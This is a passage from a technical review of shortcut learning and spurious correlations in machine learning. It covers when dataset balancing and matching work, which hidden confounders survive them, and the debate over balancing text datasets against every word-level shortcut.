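The test set included high digits with red noise, which had never occurred in training. The network apparently got all of them wrong, which would account for the worst-group accuracy of zero. This test changed how the colour was produced, whereas risk-invariance covers only changes in how often the attribute accompanies each label. The two average accuracies imply that the network was right on roughly three-quarters of the low digits with blue noise, if it got the red low digits right. Its worst-group accuracy would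 therefore have been about 75% under the original colouring rule. Its error would still have varied with the correlation, but far less than one would infer from a worst-group accuracy of zero.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already explained this failure with a numerical example. The input consists of two measurements, y − z plus noise and y + z plus less noise, where y is the label and z the attribute. Adding them cancels z and leaves 2y plus noise. In balanced data, however, z itself acts as noise, and the best prediction gives more weight to the less noisy measurement. Some of z then remains in the prediction and causes errors when its relation to y changes.

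Their remedy first balances the data by reweighting or with a generative model. It then looks for a representation that predicts the label well and that, once known, leaves the attribute with no further information about the label. They prove that predictions based on such a representation never do worse, on average, than predictions made without the input, however the correlation between attribute and label changes.

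### The conditions for balancing to work

Schrouff and colleagues prove that two conditions on the original data are enough. Write C for the core feature and R for the rest of the input:

- P(C | Y, A) = P(C | Y). Within each class, the core feature has the same distribution for every attribute value.
- P(R | Y, C, A) = P(R | A). Once the attribute is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label or the core feature.

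If both conditions hold, the best possible predictor on the jointly balanced data is risk-invariant and optimal. The coloured digits meet both. The reviews violate the condition on the core feature, for reasons explained below, and the cross and the entangled colour violate the condition on the rest of the input. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work in some tasks that don't meet them.

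In Waterbirds, the core feature is independent of the background within each class because Sagawa and colleagues chose each background using only the bird's class. Natural photographs might not meet this requirement. For example, most waterbirds photographed on land might be geese, and most of those photographed on water might be ducks.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, had already proved that balancing works for a graph like the one for the coloured digits. Matton and colleagues assume the same kind of graph when they treat language models fine-tuned on balanced data as the gold standard. In their mathematics task, they attached the user's opinions according to whether the solution was correct, so the assumption about the core feature is safe. The assumption is less certain for the biographies, because if male and female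 attorneys tended to practise different kinds of law, the description of their work would depend on gender as well as occupation.

The trained network also has to come close to the best possible predictor. Its internal representation must keep the information in the core feature and let the final layers discard the attribute. Balanced data can't guarantee such a representation. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that this is why Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining succeeded only with networks first trained on large datasets.

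### Why a balanced sample is not a world without the link

Balancing the coloured digits amounts to deleting the unwanted arrows from the graph, but it doesn't always do this in a causal task, as some invented reviews show.

Suppose we have 400 reviews, half of them about books. All the book reviews are cheerful, and none of the others are. Half the book reviews are detailed, as are half the others. Readers prefer detailed reviews, but book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily than other customers. Detail is the core feature, and cheerfulness is the spurious attribute.

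| Review | Number | Share voted helpful | Weighted number after balancing | Share helpful after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, cheerful | 100 | 90% | 81 | 79% |
| Brief, cheerful | 100 | 50% | 119 | 30% |
| Detailed, not cheerful | 100 | 50% | 119 | 70% |
| Brief, not cheerful | 100 | 10% | 81 | 21% |

In the original data, 70% of the cheerful reviews and 30% of the others are helpful. Joint balancing makes both figures 50% by giving more weight to unhelpful cheerful reviews, most of which are brief, and to helpful reviews that aren't cheerful, most of which are detailed. Detail and tone were unrelated before, but after balancing, 40% of the cheerful reviews are detailed, compared with 60% of the others.

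Without the link, book buyers and other customers would vote alike. If the overall averages stayed as they are in the original data, 70% of detailed reviews and 30% of brief ones would be helpful, whatever their tone, and each row would still have 100 reviews. In the balanced data, however, tone still matters once a model knows whether a review is detailed. Of the detailed reviews, 79% of the cheerful ones are helpful, compared with 70% of the others. The paper lists balancing as producing a risk-invariant model for this kind of graph, and the scores on the Amazon reviews come close to that, but the invented example suggests that some dependence on the attribute can remain.

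Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulation. After balancing, the label and the attribute were not significantly related (p = 0.34), but the attribute and the core feature were (p < 0.0001), even though those two had been generated independently.

Balancing can still work in a causal task if the correlation came from selection. Suppose a researcher starts with reviews in which tone is unrelated to both detail and helpfulness, then keeps a larger share of the cheerful, helpful ones. This selection depends only on the label (helpfulness) and the attribute (tone), so weights based on those two can reverse it exactly.

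### Combining balancing with a penalty

Researchers can also discourage a model from using the attribute by *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Veitch and colleagues studied two such penalties, both based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The *marginal* penalty compares the model's outputs between attribute values over all examples. The *conditional* penalty makes the same comparison within each class. In fairness research, matching outputs between attribute values over all examples corresponds to demographic parity, and matching them within each class corresponds to equalised odds.

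In the invented bird collection, a perfect classifier labels 90% of the photographs with water and 2.5% of those with land as "waterbird", so the marginal penalty would penalize it even though its predictions are all correct. The conditional penalty would not, because the classifier labels waterbirds the same way on both backgrounds.

In the invented reviews, by contrast, a classifier that uses only detail passes the marginal comparison, because detailed reviews are equally common in both tones. It fails the conditional comparison, because 64% of the helpful cheerful reviews are detailed, compared with 83% of the other helpful reviews.

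The middle column below follows the theorem that Veitch and colleagues prove for purely spurious correlations, and the last column follows from the balancing weights:

| How the data arose | Suitable penalty on the original data | Suitable penalty after joint balancing |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the core feature | Conditional | Either |
| The core feature causes the label, and a hidden variable affects label and attribute | Marginal | Neither, in general |
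| The core feature causes the label, and the sample was selected by label and attribute | Conditional | Either |

Their experiments support the distinction. In one anti-causal task, changing the markings on common words changed the predicted label 1.4% of the time with the conditional penalty and 2.8% at best with the marginal one, which also greatly reduced accuracy. In another, where the model predicted whether a product was in the clothing category, the marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive to changes in sentiment. On MultiNLI, the conditional penalty clearly raised worst-group accuracy, while the marginal one did not.

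#### When the two methods interfere

Balancing the invented reviews makes detail more common among those that aren't cheerful. A marginal penalty then discourages the model from using detail, although the same penalty would have been harmless on the original data.

Schrouff and colleagues observed this interference on the Amazon reviews. When they trained on the original data with a medium or strong marginal penalty, accuracy stayed nearly constant as the test correlation changed. On jointly balanced data, medium penalties made the model less invariant. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on balanced data were also less accurate across the test sets. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing in this kind of task.

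For anti-causal tasks, Makar and colleagues instead recommend combining the weights with a marginal penalty. They show that the penalty alone leads to inaccurate models on skewed data. The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data, a few heavily weighted examples make the result unstable, and the penalty reduces this problem. Müller and Berens later found that rebalancing worked best together with a penalty on dependence, which fits this advice, since they also assume that the label causes the image.

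A penalty doesn't fix every anti-causal task. When Schrouff and colleagues added the conditional penalty to their balanced digit data, it made little difference on the plain coloured digits and markedly improved worst-group accuracy on the entangled ones. But with the green cross, worst-group accuracy fell to chance. They suggest that the penalty pushed the network to rely on the cross alone, so balancing without a penalty was the better choice.

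Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the attribute, because the penalty compares whole distributions, and changes in the model's answers to individual examples can cancel out. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that satisfying such an independence condition doesn't limit how much a model's answers can change when only the attribute changes. Checking for such changes requires pairs of examples edited to differ only in the attribute.

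### What to know about the task first

Researchers seldom have a complete causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer the causal structure from the results of networks that predicted blond hair on CelebA. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a pre-trained network raised it only to 72.6%, so a poor representation didn't seem to be the main problem. With a conditional penalty on the original data, worst-group accuracy was 14.6%. This resembled the result with the green cross, and they concluded that another confounder was probably involved.

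The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A classifier that almost always predicted "not blond" would also treat women and men alike and fail badly on one group, so the penalty may have been too strong. The test set had only 400 photographs, and worst-group accuracy with the penalty had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs.

Alloula and colleagues also consider causal graphs difficult to apply in practice. They propose checking how far a pre-trained model's representation separates the subgroups. They prove that if the model represents members of a class almost identically whatever their attribute value, and only the last layer is retrained, changing the subgroups' shares of the data can't greatly change accuracy on any subgroup. This check could show when collecting more examples of a subgroup is unlikely to help, but it doesn't address an attribute's correlation with the label.

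Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, avoids balancing and uses training data from several sources, or environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested a practical version that penalises a model if scaling its outputs up or down would reduce its loss in any one environment. If a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the right level of confidence differs between them, so a model that relies on the shortcut will be penalised in at least one.

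The experiments covered three text tasks, both causal and anti-causal, with shortcuts that came from the label, a hidden common cause or selection. The method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when the training correlation still held. It doesn't need attribute labels, but it needs environments in which the shortcut's strength varies and the real relationship stays the same. Earlier tests on naturally occurring environments had found little benefit.

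Before balancing an attribute, a researcher should find out how its correlation with the label arose. The case for balancing is strongest in an experiment where the researcher assigned the attribute according to the label alone. With natural data, it helps to compare examples within each class, for instance by checking whether the waterbirds on land belong to the same species as those on water. The researcher also needs to know whether the recorded attribute accounts for everything in the input that changes with it, and whether it alters the core feature.

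Reweighting can also distort test results. In the invented reviews, a classifier that ignores tone and calls every detailed review helpful is right on 70% of the original data. If a researcher reweights the same reviews, its accuracy rises to 74% on a balanced test set and 78% on a reversed one, because reweighting gives more weight to reviews whose votes depended more clearly on detail. Its same-correlation score minus its reversed score would be −8 points, although it never uses tone. If the researcher instead edited the tone of each review and kept its votes, the classifier would score 70% on all three sets.

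## Which confounders can survive a matched sample?

A confounder can survive matching if nobody recorded it, if it was recorded too roughly or with errors, or if it predicts the label only in combination with something else. In *matched sampling*, researchers choose examples so that the classes have the same distribution of one or more measured attributes. Group balance and joint balance do this for a single attribute, such as the background. With clinical data, researchers might match on age, sex and hospital at once.

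### What matching promises

Statisticians use matching to estimate the effects of treatments that weren't assigned at random. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe it as selecting a smaller group that resembles the treated people from a large pool of untreated people. Each person has two possible outcomes, r₁ with the treatment and r₀ without it, but researchers can observe only one. If healthier patients are more likely to have surgery, comparing them directly with patients who didn't have it makes the surgery look more beneficial than it is. Comparing patients who were equally healthy beforehand avoids this bias.

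Exact matches become rare when there are many characteristics to match. Rosenbaum and Rubin's solution is the *propensity score*, e(x) = P(z = 1 | x), the probability that a person with measured characteristics x receives the treatment (z = 1). They proved that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of x. A matched comparison then gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, provided that

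(r₁, r₀) ⊥ z | x and 0 < P(z = 1 | x) < 1.

The first condition means that, among people with the same x, the choice of treatment is independent of how they would do under either treatment. It fails if doctors considered frailty when choosing, frailty affects survival, and x doesn't include frailty. The second condition means that every kind of person could have received either one. An empty group in a shortcut test violates this second condition because it leaves nothing to match.

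Rosenbaum and Rubin's example has 1,515 heart patients, 590 of whom had surgery while the rest took drugs. Dividing them into five equal classes by propensity score lowered the median F statistic across 74 characteristics from 10.9 to 0.2. The F statistic measures how much the two treatment groups differ on a characteristic. The groups were better balanced on these characteristics than would be expected from random assignment within each class, but random assignment would also have tended to balance unmeasured characteristics. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* makes the same distinction between propensity scores and random assignment.

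King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, accept the theorems but argue against matching on the score. Two people can have the same score even though one is old and healthy and the other is young and ill. Once the groups are about as similar as random assignment would make them, discarding the pairs with the largest score differences removes people almost at random, which makes the groups less alike.

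King and Nielsen's simplest example has one man and one woman in each treatment group. If a researcher drops one person from each group at random, half the time a man remains in one group and a woman in the other. King and Nielsen recommend matching on the characteristics themselves. Researchers who match on one or two categories, such as background, can usually do this exactly, so the problem mainly affects datasets with many recorded attributes. Exact matching still depends on the assumption that the recorded attributes include every confounder.

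### Matching classes instead of treatments

In a shortcut test, the label corresponds to the treatment and the classifier's answer to the outcome. Researchers estimating a treatment effect want the two groups to be alike in everything that came before the treatment. Matched waterbirds and landbirds must still differ in the core feature, so the researcher has to decide which differences to remove. A hidden difference also matters only if it affects the input, so the photographer's name is harmless if nothing in the picture reveals it.

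Matching the classes on background makes the background useless for predicting the label, but it doesn't measure how much a different background would change the classifier's answers. That change is a treatment effect, with the background as the treatment. A researcher can observe both outcomes by running the classifier on two versions of the same photograph with different backgrounds, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time.

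### A hidden property that passes the test

Suppose a balanced test set has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, with 100 photographs in each. V, the unrecorded blur from the earlier long-lens example, appears in 80% of the waterbird photographs and 20% of the landbird photographs, whatever the background. V therefore agrees with the label in 80% of the photographs in every group.

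A classifier that uses only the blur gets 80% accuracy in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is also 80%. It gets the same accuracy on same-correlation and reversed test sets, as long as the blur keeps its link to the label. Its estimated reliance on the background is zero, which is correct, but it still ignores the birds.

Anyone who compared a classifier's errors with the blur in the photographs could tell if it relied only on blur. Such a classifier gets every photograph right when the blur agrees with the label and every one wrong when it doesn't, whereas a bird classifier with 80% accuracy would make mistakes on both kinds. On photographs in which blur is unrelated to the type of bird, the blur classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%.

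*DPA* (2024), a paper on measuring bias in classifiers, includes a similar experiment. It starts with 288 photographs for each combination of gender and the presence or absence of a sink, so gender and sinks are unrelated, and then adds a one-pixel cue. A network trained on these photographs still associated gender with sinks.

### An imbalance that matching creates

Matching can also create a correlation between the label and a property that was previously balanced. Suppose a collection has 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, and 54% of the photographs in each class are blurred. A researcher then matches on background by keeping 100 photographs from every group:

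| Group | Photographs | Blurred | Kept | Blurred among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 50 |
| Waterbird, land | 100 | 90 (90%) | 100 | 90 |
| Landbird, water | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 54 |
| Landbird, land | 900 | 486 (54%) | 100 | 54 |

Before matching, the share of waterbird photographs that are blurred is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. After matching, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, while the share for landbirds is still 0.54. Labeling every blurred photograph "waterbird" and every sharp one "landbird" is therefore correct 58% of the time after matching, up from 50% before.

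Blur was already related to the label among the photographs taken on land, but only a tenth of the waterbird photographs were taken there. Matching raised that share to half. Rosenbaum and Rubin describe a related risk with some matching methods, which reduce the differences in certain measured characteristics while increasing the difference in some combination of them.

If the researcher had recorded the blur, they could have prevented this and still kept 400 photographs. Each class would have 54 blurred and 46 sharp photographs on water, and 90 blurred and 10 sharp ones on land, so 72% of each class would be blurred. Background and blur would now be correlated with each other, but they would not help to predict the label, either separately or together.

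### Broad bands, wrong records and proxies

Researchers often match on age bands instead of exact ages, so the groups can still differ in age within a band. Suppose a matched set of X-rays has equal numbers of patients aged 60 to 79 with and without a disease, and 70% of those with the disease are in their seventies, compared with 40% of those without it. A classifier that could tell the two decades apart could then label 65% of the X-rays correctly without detecting the disease.

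Narrower bands reduce the problem. Rosenbaum and Rubin cite an earlier finding that dividing people into five classes removes at least 90% of the bias for many continuous variables. Pairing each person with the nearest available match also leaves some bias, especially when there are few candidates. In one of their simulations with a large initial difference, matching removed 67% of the bias when the pool of candidates was twice as large as the treated group and 90% when it was four times as large.

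Errors in the recorded attribute do disproportionate damage because they are concentrated in the minority groups. In the collection of 2,000 birds, suppose the recorded background is wrong for 10% of the photographs in every group. The record then lists 180 waterbirds on land, but 90 of them are actually on water.

If the researcher balances the groups using this record, a classifier that uses only the real background scores 74% on average instead of 50%. Its worst-group accuracy is 50% instead of 0%, so complete reliance on the background looks like partial reliance. Some attributes, such as gender, are especially prone to such errors. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) took people's gender from captions written by others because the subjects had not stated it.

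A proxy is a property correlated with the matched attribute. If it is related to the label only through that attribute, matching on an accurate record of the attribute removes the relation. A proxy that has its own link to the label survives matching. For example, if researchers match patients with and without a disease by hospital, but every hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, the type of machine still predicts the disease.

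People may also fail to record an attribute because they don't expect an image to reveal it. In an experiment on detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, Brown and colleagues found that networks encoding patients' self-reported race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.469). Matching on age and sex alone could leave such a shortcut in place.

### Attributes balanced singly but not in combination

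Two properties can each be unrelated to the label and still predict it together. Suppose half the photographs in each class are blurred and half have a blue tint. If waterbird photographs always have both properties or neither, and landbird photographs always have exactly one, a classifier can get every answer right from blur and tint. A propensity score based on the usual simple model, which adds a separate effect for each property, would be the same for every photograph, so matching on it would leave this pattern in place.

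Zhao and colleagues built a weaker version with handwritten digits. They split the digits evenly into two classes and turned some corner pixels white. Each of three corners was white equally often in both classes, but 94% of the images with all three corners white belonged to one class. In the trained networks' predictions, this share rose to 100%, while measures that consider one attribute at a time showed no increase in bias.

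They found similar patterns in imSitu, a collection of photographs of people's activities. "Unloading" and "indoors" each occur more often with men, but the two together occur more often with women, often because the picture shows laundry or dishes. Balancing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the 52 objects in one of their experiments already form 1,326 pairs.

An unusual source for the rare groups can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher gets all the photographs of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from zoos, where a fence is visible, and all the others from the wild. In the balanced set, half of each class has a fence. A classifier could predict the class that usually goes with the background when there is no fence, and the other class when there is one. It would be right in all four groups without using any features of the bird. To prevent this, the researcher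 would also need zoo photographs of the common combinations.

### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

The green cross that Schrouff and colleagues added to their digits remained a shortcut after they balanced colour. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) show that balancing one attribute can make a classifier rely *more* on another. They train classifiers on their dataset, UrbanCars, to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, for example an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. The background and the second object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures and 50% of test pictures.

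Li and colleagues balanced the training groups by discarding images, using labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated from the gaps they report. "Training mix" is accuracy with the groups weighted as in the original training data. The ordinary models differ slightly because they used the same labels to decide when to stop training.

| Labels used | Training | Training mix | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
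|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary | 97.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| | Balanced | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Object | Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 28.8 |
| | Balanced | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Both | Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| | Balanced | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the background increased the accuracy drop caused by an unusual object from 11.3 to 36.4 points. Balancing the object increased the drop caused by an unusual background from 15.4 to 60.2 points. In both cases, the cue still correlated with the label became more important.

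A researcher who had recorded only the background could easily miss this. After balancing, the classifier scores about 75% on both usual and unusual backgrounds when the objects are evenly divided. Most of the remaining errors occur when the object is unusual, but to this researcher they would look like ordinary difficulty.

If the classes are the same size, discarding images to balance one cue also shrinks the training set to about a tenth of its size, and balancing both shrinks it to about a hundredth. The smaller training set probably explains much of the low accuracy in the last row. It can't fully explain the greater reliance on the second object, because group DRO, which discards nothing, also increased that loss, to 26.9 points. But balancing the background raised accuracy on images in which both cues were unusual from 29.3% to 56.8%.

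### Balanced datasets and gender

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) showed early on how much confounding can remain in a balanced dataset. They trained networks to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and activities in imSitu. They then trained a second program to guess the gender of the person in the picture from the network's output alone.

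The second program can partly guess gender even from correct labels if, say, more women than men appear with plates. Wang and colleagues therefore also had it guess gender from the true labels, with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the network's predictions. They called the difference between the two results bias amplification. In the balanced versions, each object or activity appears about equally often with men and women.

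| Dataset | Training images | Gender guessed from labels with random errors | Gender guessed from network output | Amplification in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing made the labels much less informative about gender, but the amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, cooking might occur equally often with men and women, but if children are often present when people cook, a network could use them to recognise cooking. Since children appear more often with women overall, the network would then predict cooking too often for women.

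They didn't test this explanation directly. Part of the amplification may also come from the measurement, because the second program received the network's exact scores but only yes-or-no labels. A score can reveal more about a picture than a yes or no, even if the network doesn't use gender to recognise objects. The result is good evidence that balanced labels don't remove gender information from a network's output, but weaker evidence that the network relies on gender.

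In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tried to balance the unlabelled features too. They used an image generator to replace the people in COCO photographs, making one version of each scene with a woman and one with a man. Everything outside the replaced region, labelled or not, then occurs equally often with both genders. For each version, they generated 30 candidates and kept the one that best matched the generator's instructions and the original's objects and colours.

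On real test images, a standard network trained on these pairs had a bias amplification of 7.5 by a similar measure, compared with 13.4 for the original data, 9.7 for repeating examples and 12.2 for discarding them. Its precision in recognising objects barely changed (66.0 compared with 66.4), while both kinds of resampling lowered it. The remaining 7.5 points could reflect patterns the generator introduces, such as brighter clothes on women, or the way the measure works.

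### How to look for what matching missed

#### Balance tables

The simplest check is to compare the classes on every recorded property that the researcher did *not* match on. For a yes-or-no property with frequencies p₁ and p₀ in the two classes, the standardised difference is

(p₁ − p₀)/√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/2].

In the example where matching created an imbalance, the standardised difference rises from 0 to 0.33. *The comparative effectiveness and safety of fluticasone-salmeterol*, a study of inhalers, treats differences below 0.1 as acceptable. It also checks combinations of two variables, as well as squares and cubes, which can reveal unequal distributions when the averages are equal. Checking pairs matters in the zoo fence example because the standardised difference is 0 for the fence and 0 for the background, but 1.4 for "fence and water together".

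These tables are easy to make, but King and Nielsen found that of 230 applied papers that matched on propensity scores, only 6% repeatedly checked the balance to improve their matching. The tables also can't include a property that nobody recorded, such as the blur in the first example.

Researchers should finish matching before they see the classifier's scores. In *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) define the design of a study as the work done before anyone examines the outcomes. King and Nielsen explain that choosing the largest of several estimates gives a biased result even if each estimate is unbiased. Reporting the classifier's best score from several matched test sets would introduce the same bias.

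#### Classifiers that see only nuisance features

Researchers can also cover the core feature in the matched images and train a second classifier on what remains. If the classes are the same size and this classifier does clearly better than 50% on new images, something outside the covered area still predicts the label. With the birds covered, the classifier could reach 80% by using the blur, even though nobody had thought of it. It can also use combinations of features.

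Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, used this approach to look for cues to gender. With people hidden behind rectangles, a network still distinguished pictures of men from pictures of women with an AUROC of 0.708 on COCO and 0.630 on OpenImages, another photo collection. A simple model given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each image reached 0.580 and 0.591. Meister and colleagues think one reason is that many pictures of men show grassy sports fields. Their results with covered people and backgrounds were similar on versions of the datasets with equal numbers of men and women.

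A good score shows that a cue is available, but it doesn't show that the original classifier uses it. A poor score doesn't rule out cues inside the covered area, such as lighting on the bird, or cues that the second classifier had too little data to learn. The shape of the cover can also be a cue. White silhouettes of people on a black background gave an AUROC of 0.748 on COCO, and a bird's silhouette would reveal much of the core feature.

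#### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain their result. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* suggests doing a sensitivity analysis when substantial imbalance remains after adjustment.

If a hidden property agrees with the label for a fraction v of the examples in every group, a classifier that uses only that property has a worst-group accuracy of v. A property with v = 0.8 could explain a worst-group accuracy of 80%, but not one of 95%. If the strongest nuisance feature researchers can find agrees with the label only 60% of the time, a hidden one that agrees 95% of the time becomes less plausible.

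Several weak cues can together predict the label well. If three properties each agree with the label 80% of the time and their errors are independent within each class, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. With five such properties, it is right about 94% of the time. This calculation gives an idea of how much hidden information a shortcut would need, but it doesn't establish that the data contain that information.

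#### Paired edits

Editing one attribute, as in the biographies, also holds every unrecorded property constant, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the edit or its artefacts.

Li and colleagues used such pairs to test a shortcut they had found in ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. Many training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton photos in the validation set do. When the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation image, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

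The overall fall could partly reflect the watermark covering other objects. The rise is stronger evidence of reliance on the watermark, because covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network's carton predictions also highlighted the watermark. A paired test needs a suspected cue, such as the watermark, because someone has to choose what to edit. In the first V example, replacing water with land but keeping the blur would leave every answer unchanged, so the test would not reveal the reliance on blur.

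## Can a dataset be balanced against every shortcut, and should it be?

The debate about balancing a dataset against every shortcut is mostly about text, because a program can count how often each word occurs with each label. Nobody can list every property of a photograph that might correlate with a label.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the strict standard that no single word should help predict the label. With two labels, every word would have to occur equally often with both, including "amazing", which occurs mostly in positive film reviews but can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A classifier that relies on "amazing" has learned how reviewers tend to write. Gardner and colleagues accept that this is useful for sorting reviews, but they want datasets that test whether a model understands how words combine.

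### Why larger datasets show more biased words

Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a process of rejection. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the people collecting the data reject a negative example containing it with probability r and draw another. They keep all the positive examples and a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so the share of positive examples among those with the word becomes

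1/(1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share rises from 50% to 52.6%. To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias, and n the number of times the word occurs. With r = 0.1, z is about 0.5 for a word that occurs 100 times, 1.7 for 1,000 times and 5.3 for 10,000 times. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect and does nothing to remove it.

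They applied the test to SNLI, which contains sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. Because they tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, a z of about 5. A great many words still exceeded it. Pairs containing "nobody" were almost always labeled as contradictions, while common words such as "for" and "to" had much weaker correlations with a label.

The number of words over the threshold is a poor measure of how biased a dataset is. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset, although a random sample has the same biases on average. But trained models seem to learn the correlations. They tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it a single word and no other text. The model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the strongest evidence of bias than for the 50 with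 the weakest. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural, so a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. Their first example is a training set of four reviews:

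| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard, but a classifier can still memorise the word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will mislabel "not very good", and it will have to guess the label when "good" appears alone.

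The obvious remedy is to balance the pairs too. Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example is the XOR function, whose answer is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Answer needed in a second copy to balance the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs determine the answer only in combination, like blur and tint in the earlier example. After pair balancing, every pair occurs once with each answer, so no model could learn the function. The same happens in any collection of texts if researchers balance all combinations of words up to the length of the longest text.

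This argument is sound, but it concerns an extreme case. XOR has only two inputs, so balancing every pair of values means giving identical inputs contradictory answers. Longer inputs can avoid this contradiction. For example, if the answer is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, every pair of values already occurs equally often with both answers, and a model can still learn the function from all three inputs.

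The four reviews can also be improved without contradictory labels. Suppose a researcher adds "good" and "not very bad" as positive examples, and "bad" and "not very good" as negative ones. Each individual word is still balanced across the labels, and "very good" now occurs once with each label. Reviews containing both "not" and "good" are still always negative, as they should be.

Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether real datasets have such a middle ground, where no shortcuts remain but there is still enough to learn. They object to trying to remove every spurious correlation, but they grant that balancing can remove some of them and improve generalisation, which fits the benefits of group balance described earlier.

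Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which researchers remove the examples that current models find easy, and stronger models then solve the filtered dataset. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 47% for the first models to 93%. They attribute such gains to subtler correlations, but better understanding of language could also produce the same scores.

### Correlations that a model needs

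Choosing to balance "very good" but not "not good" requires knowing English. Eisenstein (2022) makes a similar point in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a reply to Gardner and colleagues. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be correlated with positive reviews, and the z test would flag both words. But replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the opinion, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged.

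The test can also miss words that matter. If "isn't" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, the word by itself doesn't help predict the label, but removing it from a sentence reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) divides suspect features into irrelevant and necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good model should give the same answer whichever name appears. Negation is necessary for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, although it isn't sufficient. Removing "not" should often change a good model's answer. Balancing negation across the labels doesn't make the word irrelevant, because the model still has to learn how it combines with the rest of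 the sentence.

This also complicates testing. To test whether a model relies on word overlap between two sentences, researchers need pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, and writing these can introduce unfamiliar grammar. Joshi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. On such pairs, it scored 93.6% in MultiNLI itself but 56.2% in HANS, a test set built to expose the shortcut. Some of the errors on HANS may therefore come from difficult grammar.

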